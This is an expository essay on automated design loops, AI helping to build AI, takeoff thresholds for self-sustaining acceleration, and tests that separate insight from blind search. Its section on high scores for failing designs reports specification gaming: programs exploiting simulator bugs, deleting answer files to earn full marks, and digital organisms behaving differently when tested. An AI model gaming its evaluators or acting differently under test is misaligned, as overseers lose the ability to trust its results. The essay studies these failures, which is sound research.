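# Detecting a takeoff threshold in automated AI research and design

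## Automated design loops and the idea of a takeoff threshold

An automated design loop repeatedly proposes candidate designs, scores them and builds the next candidates from the best. Nobody needs to understand why a winning design works, or to have a clever idea at any particular step. Some of these loops now work on parts of AI systems, which is one way AI helps to build AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists small early cases of AI helping to build AI: AI systems have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and run experiments to improve other AI systems step by step.

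One question about automated design loops is whether a loop that improves designs without human insight is anything more than search, the mechanical trying-out of possibilities until a good one turns up. Another is what would show that such a loop has begun to speed itself up, so that each improved AI system hastens the making of the next. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. A loop that tries changes at random might stumble on a faster way to run its own tests and so speed itself up without any insight, while even a brilliant designer might find that every improvement makes the next one harder to get.

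### The parts of a design loop

A design loop has a proposer, which generates candidates, and an evaluator, which scores them. It also needs a selection rule that decides which candidates survive, a memory that carries results forward, and a budget that limits the number of tries.

A home baker who knows nothing about yeast could use a design loop to improve her bread. Every Saturday she rolls dice to change the water, salt and rising time in her best recipe so far, and bakes three loaves. Her family marks each loaf out of ten. She writes the winning recipe in a notebook, starts from it the following week, and stops when a large sack of flour runs out. The dice are the proposer, the family is the evaluator, keeping the winner is the selection rule, the notebook is the memory and the flour is the budget. After a few months the bread will probably be better, though nobody in the house could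 explain why.

The baker still chose what could vary and how to score the results. She let the water, salt and time vary but not the oven temperature, so rolling the dice can never produce a recipe that depends on a hotter oven. She scored each loaf by its taste on the day, so one that goes stale by evening can win. If she replaces the dice with a language model trained on every cookbook, she changes only the proposer. To find out whether the language model adds anything, she would have to compare it with a search baseline, which is a simple method, such as the dice, given the same amount of flour.

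A loop without insight can still be powerful. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced human-level intelligence, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010). He took this as a reason to think that people, who do have foresight, could get there much faster. On that view, insight mostly reduces the number of attempts needed, so one can infer little about a loop's insight from its results without also knowing how many attempts it was allowed.

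In AI research the human share is larger than the baker's, but it has been shrinking. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It divides the work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results, choose among ideas, allocate computing power and design benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, find efficiency gains and build datasets. At the time, AI systems helped most with engineering. In design-loop terms, people still did much of the proposing, built most of the evaluator and held the budget.

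Even then, parts of the evaluator had begun to shift from people to AI. Companies were using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, and one employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Anyone who claims that a loop runs on its own therefore has to specify how much people still do and where in the loop they do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same requirement to the idea of autonomous self-improvement.

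A successor system is an AI system built partly with the work of an earlier one. Ord writes the chain as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for all such processes, including those where humans still do almost all the work and those where the gains soon stop. The word "self" misleads people, because no program has to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the word as purely structural. Its narrowest definition of recursive self-improvement is AI producing better code and designs for next-generation systems, from network architectures to chips. But a loop may improve one component, for example by halving the compute needed for one calculation, without making the successor any better at research.

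### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for expecting such a chain to run away in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he concluded, in the passage that Chalmers quotes, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive by 2000.

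Chalmers restated the argument in steps to find out which assumption it depends on. In his version, AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ is its creator. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ by some margin and is the better designer, so it can create an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least the same margin. AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and enough repetitions lead to something far beyond human intelligence. This requires every gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good assumed this thesis when he wrote "unquestionably."

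The thesis could easily be false. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains never exceed about 21% above the starting point, however many generations pass. Every machine in that series designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but no explosion happens. The natural explanation for such a pattern is that designers make the easy improvements first, leaving harder problems for the better designers that follow. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling or correlates poorly with design skill.

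A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (updated in January 2018) notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. The post argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. It calls this very plausible but concedes that nobody can know.

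I don't think chess can settle the matter, because the argument leans heavily on the choice of scale.

Equal steps in a chess rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. More generally, Chalmers observed that for almost any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Recent modellers have largely avoided this problem by tracking computational efficiency, which has a definite unit. Ord objects that they are therefore modelling an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than an intelligence explosion.

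### Four claims that "takeoff" runs together

Progress is fast when its rate is high, whether or not that rate is increasing. The CITP post notes that computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in total. This growth was steady in proportional terms, like that of a savings account earning 1% interest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) defines "R&D automatability" as the point where AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ humans after that point, because of regulation or slow adoption. Automation also doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that full automation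 would speed up progress by adding a huge number of automated researchers, but that the pace would keep rising only if the feedback outran diminishing returns, so a large jump could later fade.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. The takeoff threshold is the point at which the feedback from AI into AI research becomes strong enough for this. Feedback alone is not evidence that the threshold has been crossed, since better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. Faster progress at a company that has doubled its staff and computing power is not evidence either, because the added inputs could explain it. Full automation isn't necessary, since a fixed human workforce with sufficiently strong AI help could also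 meet the definition. The acceleration need not last, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that stall once the parts of research that AI helps least become the bottleneck.

In singular growth, capability in a mathematical model reaches infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this case, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the phrase for years of progress compressed into months or less. Someone could consistently expect that compression while denying that capability will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before then.

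The following invented numbers show how the growth patterns differ. Each column starts at 2.

| Year | Linear: add 2 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: square each year | Singular: 10 divided by the years left until year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
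| 5 | 12 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | no finite value |

After one year the linear, exponential and squaring columns are identical, so a single interval cannot distinguish them. The singular column is the slowest at first and only catches up with the linear one in year 4. The level of capability is therefore a poor guide, and the factor by which it grows each year is more informative. That factor falls in the linear column and stays at 2 in the exponential one. It rises from 2 to 4 to 16 in the squaring column and from 1.25 to 1.33 to 1.5 in the singular one. Self-sustaining acceleration means that this factor rises while outside inputs are held constant.

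Many economic models make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of the current level. In these models, any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that the level becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations give faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. For instance, when the speed is proportional to the level times its logarithm, the level squares at regular intervals. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not by itself evidence of singular growth, which on his analysis also requires the time for each round of feedback to shrink towards zero.

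### Three terms of measurement

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers leads to half a per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is roughly that one per cent better algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than one per cent.

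Two measures of AI capability are in common use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, but its scores have no natural unit such as hours or dollars.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. At the 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

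### Why the question is live in 2026

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own measurement that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. This figure measures automation but doesn't show whether the takeoff threshold has been reached. What Cunningham and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains have not reached the threshold and are likely approaching it, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation, so the two papers don't provide independent estimates.

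Participants with strong views at the 2025 workshop tended to fall into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other expected a slower rise and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues trace the split to different assumptions about how AI research works, so both camps could look at the same new data and keep their forecasts. They conclude that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, especially because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

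## How automated search finds designs without human insight

The oldest kind of design loop copies a design with random errors and keeps the best copies. Engineers later connected it to simulators and physical test equipment, and more recently researchers have replaced the random errors with changes proposed by a language model. People still decide in advance on the score, the budget, and the representation, which is the form in which the loop writes down a candidate.

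### Mutation and selection

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins published a toy example of how far selection outperforms chance. The target is the *Hamlet* line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A computer generating ten million random strings a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have produced the line.

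Dawkins's program starts from one random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It compares every copy with a 28-character target and makes the next batch from the closest one. In the run he printed, 20 characters were right by generation 20, 24 by generation 30, 27 by generation 40 and all 28 by generation 43.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a slower version. It picks one of the 28 positions at random, replaces its character with one of the 26 alternatives, and keeps the change only if it adds a match. When *k* characters are still wrong, a change adds a match with probability *k*/28 × 1/26 = *k*/728, so the next improvement takes 728/*k* tries on average. From a start with 27 wrong characters, the search takes an average of 728 × (1/27 + 1/26 + … + 1/2 + 1) tries, or about 2,830. Progress slows towards the end although the procedure never changes. The first improvement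 takes about 27 tries on average and the last takes 728, about a quarter of the total.

The search is fast because the evaluator contains the finished phrase and gives credit for each correct character separately, so the loop never has to get two characters right at once. If the evaluator gave credit only for complete words, the eight letters of METHINKS would have to appear together, and random typing produces them about once in 280 billion tries. A region like this, where no small change raises the score, is called a plateau.

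Dawkins warned that his weasel program, which selects mutated strings by their resemblance to a target phrase, is misleading about biology because natural evolution has no distant target. It is also misleading about engineering, because anyone who could write the finished design into the evaluator would not need to search for it. A useful search loop needs an evaluator that can score how good a design is without having the finished design built in.

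### Scoring by simulation and by physical test

For antennas, that evaluator is software that calculates how a wire of a given shape will radiate. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used this software to design an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. They describe their method as automated cut-and-try engineering, in which a computer searches millions of designs instead of an engineer intelligently searching far fewer.

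Their program represented each antenna as a set of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. It varied the instructions, built the resulting shape in software and simulated it. A formula then combined several penalties into one score, where lower was better. One penalty was for power that reflected back instead of radiating, and others were for weak signals in the directions that mattered. Once a design met the requirement for reflected power, reducing it further improved the score less, and a little beyond the requirement it stopped improving the score at all.

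The engineers also used their experience with wire antennas to choose the basic design, four identical arms at right angles, so the program had to evolve only one arm. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team ran two algorithms that represented and scored antennas differently, and built the best antenna from each. According to SpaceNews, the initial design process took the computers about ten hours.

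While the antennas were going through flight tests, the mission's planned orbit changed, and the satellites now also needed a usable signal directly above the antenna. A symmetrical four-armed antenna has a blind spot there. More searching could not have helped, because every design the program could express had the same fault. The engineers recognised this and gave the program a new set of designs to search, with a single arm instead of four. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to make precisely, and changed how the program scored designs. They had a new antenna within a month.

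On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two antennas of a contractor's conventional design achieved 38% efficiency, while two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. This is a good result for automated search, but the comparison includes only one human design and comes from the team that built the evolved antenna.

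Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, loaded every candidate circuit onto a real chip and measured what it did, instead of using a simulator (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other, which many people told Thompson couldn't be done. It had no clock to time the tones with, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to distinguish.

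He used a 100-cell corner of the chip. Its configuration was specified by 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations. The search began with 50 random strings of bits. Each generation, it kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, mostly from the higher-ranked parents, often splicing two parents together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each child. Each test took five seconds, so the roughly 250,000 tests over 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

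The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change after that.

Thompson had difficulty finding a workable score. In earlier experiments he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and these failed for the same reason that Dawkins's program would fail if it gave credit only for whole words. He then scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, which rewarded small improvements. At first, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a little credit through a quirk of the measurement, and the population did not improve beyond them until he adjusted two constants so that copying scored zero.

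The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet performance suffered when Thompson held their values fixed. He suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers avoid such effects because they cannot calculate them. Thompson wrote that a person designing this circuit on paper would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. The search loop required no theory of the circuit, so it could find designs that a careful engineer would have excluded.

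However, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution and began to falter outside it. Later accounts have made it sound more fragile. For example, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

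### High scores for designs that fail

Thompson's circuit worked, though by strange means. Many other loops have produced candidates that scored excellently but didn't do the intended job at all. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers who work with simulated evolution.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls how hard the brakes grip the drums that hold the cable. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft and its pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing without any stress.

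An automated search can exploit errors in its simulator without detecting them. A simulator is an approximation that its makers have checked mainly on ordinary cases. The search tries thousands of unusual designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which tend to include some that the simulator overrates. A longer search is more likely to reach designs that trigger rare errors, so searching longer can make the winning design worse in reality while its score improves.

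One soft-robot simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with few cells, so very small bodies could sink into the floor between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out. The evolved robots shrank to a handful of cells and vibrated across the ground using the energy these corrections added. In another project, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms and asked for arrangements with low energy. The search returned all the atoms stacked on a single point. The physicists patched the model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

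Automated search can also exploit weaknesses in software tests. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, was once used on a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and the evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors received full marks.

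Charles Ofria's case is harder to fix, because his candidates behaved differently when tested. He wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy faster. He measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms that used their speed-up only some of the time could still slip through. He eventually had to track copying rates along each family line in the main population. The evasion required no plan to deceive, because the test itself had removed every mutant that showed its speed there.

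Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often such surprises happen. They believe the most common kind in their field is probably a gap between the score researchers intended and the one they actually used. Some results that look like cheating are genuine. One team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of foot contact, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. In another case, a program seemed too short to work, but it gave the right answer on every possible input.

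The score alone is not enough to distinguish the elbow-walker from the vibrating robot. Researchers told them apart with checks that had played no part in selection, such as watching a video. For the ST5 antenna, researchers tested the physical antenna in an echo-free chamber.

### A language model as the proposer

Random changes to the text of a computer program usually break it, which makes ordinary mutation a poor way to search for programs. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, use a language model to propose the changes instead. The user supplies an evaluator and one or more starting programs, and the loop then runs as follows:

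1. Sample one or more parent programs from the store, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them into a prompt that describes the problem, and ask the language model for a changed version.
3. Run the new program.
4. Check that its output obeys the rules of the problem, and compute a score.
5. Store the program with its score if it earns a place.
6. Return to the first step until the budget runs out.

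FunSearch keeps several separate populations (islands) so that one early success cannot fill the whole store with its descendants. AlphaEvolve also draws on MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by chosen features and keeps the best one of each type. A slow but unusual program can then survive beside a fast conventional one and later become a parent. FunSearch evolves a single Python function, while AlphaEvolve can change any block of code that the user opens to it (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026, *ImprovEvolve*). Google has applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics and to its own data centres but has not released it, so outside researchers mostly work with open reimplementations such as OpenEvolve.

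In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to study how many cells of a grid can be marked without any three rows and three columns crossing in nine marked cells. This maximum is the grid's Zarankiewicz number. For 11 rows and 21 columns, it turned out to be 116 of the 231 cells.

Their loop began with a program that marked only a few cells. In each round, a language model rewrote a stored program, and the new version produced two grids. The first grid scored −1 if it broke the rule. Otherwise it scored one point per marked cell, doubled if the count equalled the best so far and quadrupled if it beat it. The second grid could break the rule, and it scored a little if it did so less often than expected by chance. This second score rewarded near misses, much as Thompson's graded voltage score had.

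The search ran three phases of 100 rounds for each grid size. Cheaper models did more of the early work, and Claude Opus 4.6 joined later. The search then ran more phases until the count reached the known upper limit or a phase passed without improvement. Each phase took about ten minutes, and each grid size cost roughly $15 to $30 in total.

Of 44 sizes with no known answer, the loop settled three by reaching the proven upper limit. Bhan and colleagues point out that many of its grids for the other 41 could be optimal, since the known upper limits may be too high. But they also tried seven sizes with known answers, and the loop found the best grid for only four. A lack of improvement therefore doesn't show whether the loop has found the best possible grid or is stuck on a plateau.

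The winning programs make it difficult to say how many attempts the loop needed. Of the seven that matched an upper limit or a known value, two did little more than print a finished grid. Three others were themselves search procedures that removed marks at random and put them back wherever the rule allowed. One proposed program can try many grids each time it runs, so a few hundred proposals aren't comparable with Thompson's 250,000 circuits. The budget also leaves out the work of the programmers whose code the language model learned from.

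### What human code adds, and where it gets in the way

A proposer trained on human code brings many earlier human ideas into the search, so it starts far ahead of random mutation. Kravatskiy and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's first programs took varied approaches and performed competitively before any evolution. Stronger models also help later in the search. Bhan and colleagues found cheaper models adequate for building a basic program, but needed more advanced ones to get close to the upper limits.

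That stock also steers the search towards familiar methods. Kravatskiy and colleagues report that language models asked to write a complete optimisation program tend to rely on off-the-shelf routines, which work poorly on jagged problems, where a tiny change can turn a good solution into an invalid one. Bhan and colleagues had to explicitly discourage their models from resorting to pure random search. A model trained on circuits that people designed would probably seldom propose anything like Thompson's unconnected cells, because competent designers leave such cells out.

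Kravatskiy and colleagues responded by giving the model a smaller task. It wrote one function to create a starting solution, another to improve it and a third to disturb it at random. A fixed procedure written by people combined these functions. It repeatedly disturbed and improved the best solution, keeping any gain. They tested this on packing 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The best human solution had a side of 3.9434, AlphaEvolve had reduced it to 3.9301, and their method reached 3.9245. But commercial optimisation software had already reached 3.9249 without an evolutionary loop, so the language model's contribution is uncertain until the method is compared with a search baseline.

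The program evolved for 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16. An ordinary loop on the same problem produced a program that made the hexagons overlap when the researchers tried it on larger numbers. Nothing in that loop had favoured a general method over one that happened to work for 11.

An expert then edited the successful program by hand, replacing its optimisation routine and loosening some of its settings. This reduced the side for 23 hexagons from 5.4848 to 5.4000, a new record. Kravatskiy and colleagues call the edits minor, and they changed few lines of code, but the loop hadn't found them.

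Automated search can also repeat itself. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *TurboEvolve* that separate requests to a model with similar parent programs can return near-duplicates, that worthwhile gains may take thousands of evaluations, and that results vary considerably between runs. Their system asks for several distinct candidates in one request. If three rounds in a row add nothing to an island's store, it asks for more candidates at a time, up to seven, and if all three add something, it asks for fewer. This is a mechanical response to a plateau, and it cannot help when the solution lies outside what the model would ever propose. In preliminary trials, Kravatskiy and colleagues found that using separate islands added complexity without any benefit.

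Mathematics suits these loops partly because its evaluators are hard to exploit. A program can check every set of three rows and three columns in a grid, which leaves no doubt about the result. An evaluator that relies on a simulator or an incomplete set of tests is still open to the failures that Lehman and colleagues describe, whether evolution or a language model proposes the candidates. For example, a program written by a language model can delete an answer file just as easily as an evolved program can, unless the people running the loop prevent it.

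In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first evolves an algorithm "purely by fitness", without needing to understand it, and then has a language model search the literature and write a paper on why the winner works. They tested it on error correction for quantum computers and on neural networks that solve physics equations. They report that in both fields the search found mechanisms that people can interpret and that were new to the literature. They also argue that most earlier systems could make only incremental refinements because they changed one function inside a fixed template, whereas theirs can also rearrange how the functions fit together. People still supplied the original code, the data and the evaluator. Because the system produced its explanation after the search had ended, the explanation cannot show that understanding guided the search.

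## Tests that tell insight from mere search

A test for insight has to compare a proposer with a search baseline on the same problem, or make the proposer commit to its proposal before any results are in. Writers disagree about what such a test would detect, because some think insight is only search done in the head.

### Two accounts of insight

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. He called trials "blind" because the thinker can't know in advance which will succeed, though some trials may be more likely than others. On this account, a thinker runs most trials in the mind. A home baker who imagines fifty loaves and bakes only the three that seem best has still searched through all fifty. Campbell accepted that people also take shortcuts, such as rejecting a recipe at a glance, but he held that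 each shortcut stores the lessons of earlier blind trials and that using it still involves some trial and error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took a different view in blog posts in 2008. He called both evolution and human intelligence optimisation processes, which hit small targets in large spaces of possibilities, but he thought they worked differently. Evolution keeps changes that help immediately, while an engineer with a model of the problem can reason backwards from the goal and combine several changes that would each be useless alone. If the evaluator in Dawkins's program gave credit only for complete words, mutation would stall before producing METHINKS, but someone who knows *Hamlet* could write the word at the first attempt. Campbell could reply that this person only remembers what Shakespeare found by trial and error.

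The two accounts differ on what happens inside the designer and where its knowledge came from, but both predict that a designer with insight needs fewer external tests. An evaluator can measure this reduction without settling whether the designer's internal process is search. A workable definition of insight is therefore knowledge of a problem that lets a designer reach good designs with fewer external tests than a search baseline needs.

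### Where an advantage has to come from

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved what they called the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation. The basic one concerns a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and search methods that never test the same candidate twice. Let *f* be one way of assigning scores to all the candidates, and let *d* be the list of scores that a method has seen after *m* tests. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

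Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. Averaged over all problems, no method does better than any other.

A baker has three recipes, A, B and C, each of which is either good or bad, so there are eight possible assignments. If she tests any two recipes, she finds a good one in six of the eight, even if she uses the first result to choose the second recipe. If she learns that exactly one recipe is good and that it isn't A, only two assignments remain. Her advantage comes entirely from this knowledge, which lets her test B and then C and always succeed. Testing A and then B would succeed half the time.

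Despite the theorem, one method could beat another on every problem anyone cares about. The theorem averages over many assignments of scores, most of which have no pattern, whereas real engineering problems do. But it does imply that when a design loop beats its baseline, something in the loop must fit the problem, as the evaluator did in Dawkins's program. It could also be the proposer's training, the representation, a hint in the prompt or the shape of the score.

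### What a good guess is worth

If an informed proposer succeeds once in 1,000 tries and a blind one once in 1,000,000, the informed proposer is 1,000 times as likely to succeed on each try. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, its knowledge amounts to about 10 bits, the same as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that each rule out half the candidates.

That knowledge can still cost more than it saves. Suppose a blind proposer needs a million tries on average to succeed, at one cent each, and an informed proposer needs 1,000, at $50 each. The informed proposer makes 99.9% fewer tries but spends $50,000 on average, five times the blind proposer's $10,000.

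This calculation leaves out the cost of testing each proposal. If each test costs four cents, the two methods each cost about $50,000. If each test costs $100, the informed proposer costs $150,000 and the blind one about $100 million. Blind guessing is therefore cheaper only when testing is nearly free, as it is when a program checks a packing of circles, and is far more expensive when each test requires training a large neural network. Most published comparisons use problems with cheap tests, so they may understate how much insight would save in the most expensive parts of AI research.

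### Comparing design loops with simple baselines

An early result in automated machine learning showed the risk of leaving out baselines. Neural architecture search automates the search for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search that stopped unpromising candidates early did at least as well on two standard tasks as ENAS, a leading method at the time. This was probably because people had already restricted the search to arrangements that mostly worked.

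A longer dispute concerns chip design. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a learning system could lay out the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's public code in 2023 and reported that it often did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the tests had used far too little computing power, stopped training too soon, and left out pre-training, in which the system first trains on other chips.

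The last objection matters most for judging insight, because pre-training is where the system would have acquired its knowledge of chips. A comparison that omits pre-training tests the search procedure without that knowledge, while one that includes it must decide how much of the pre-training to count toward each new chip. That amount depends on how many chips the pre-training is divided among, so two careful teams could get different results.

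Language models make the same accounting problem larger. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared elaborate loops with two simple ones. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs from the problem description alone, and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a random handful of earlier programs that ran without crashing. Neither baseline favours high-scoring parents, so both lack evolution's "survival of the fittest".

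Their main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. For machine-learning competitions they used AIDE, a loop built for that purpose.

| Tasks | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work | $20 of language-model use per problem | Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4, sequential sampling on 6 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on 2, sequential sampling on 6 |
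| Ten hard optimisation problems | 50 programs each | Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| Designing a procedure by which a small model answers competition mathematics questions | About 50 to 90 tested designs | No clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling; both did worse than taking a majority vote among repeated answers |

In the last task, much of the winning designs' apparent success was due to luck. Each loop tested its designs on only a few questions and kept the highest scorer, so a mediocre design often won by chance. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, compared with about five for the majority vote.

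The mathematical results rest on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Changing one of the problems gave a clearer result. AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison had reduced a bound in mathematical analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. The new search space, which people designed, improved the bound about twenty times as much as the earlier searching had, whichever method was used.

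Hints in the prompt can also make a loop look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve reached a known record in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, and in one out of three without that advice.

### Choosing a fair budget

Even when they use the same prompts, researchers have to decide what else to hold equal. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary loops on five tasks, running each loop 40 times per task for 200 rounds. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, the loop that ranked last on a single run ranked first on the best of 40. Most papers report only one to three runs, so a published winner may have ranked first because of the size of the budget.

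The same team then measured the cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that language model companies charge for. Evolutionary prompts are long because they contain the current program and some of its ancestors. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one evolutionary proposal cost about six times as much as one independent sample, so it has to be about six times as likely to succeed to be worth its price.

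With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 pairings of loop and task, including one where evolution was slightly behind. The largest apparent advantage came from a scheduling program that scored five times as much as the baseline but had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, that advantage shrank to 2%.

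The other three pairings all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution outperformed sampling on these by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of small improvements, so editing a good solution keeps producing better ones. They also note that when their supply of independent samples ran out, evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving, so evolution's advantage may be larger than they measured.

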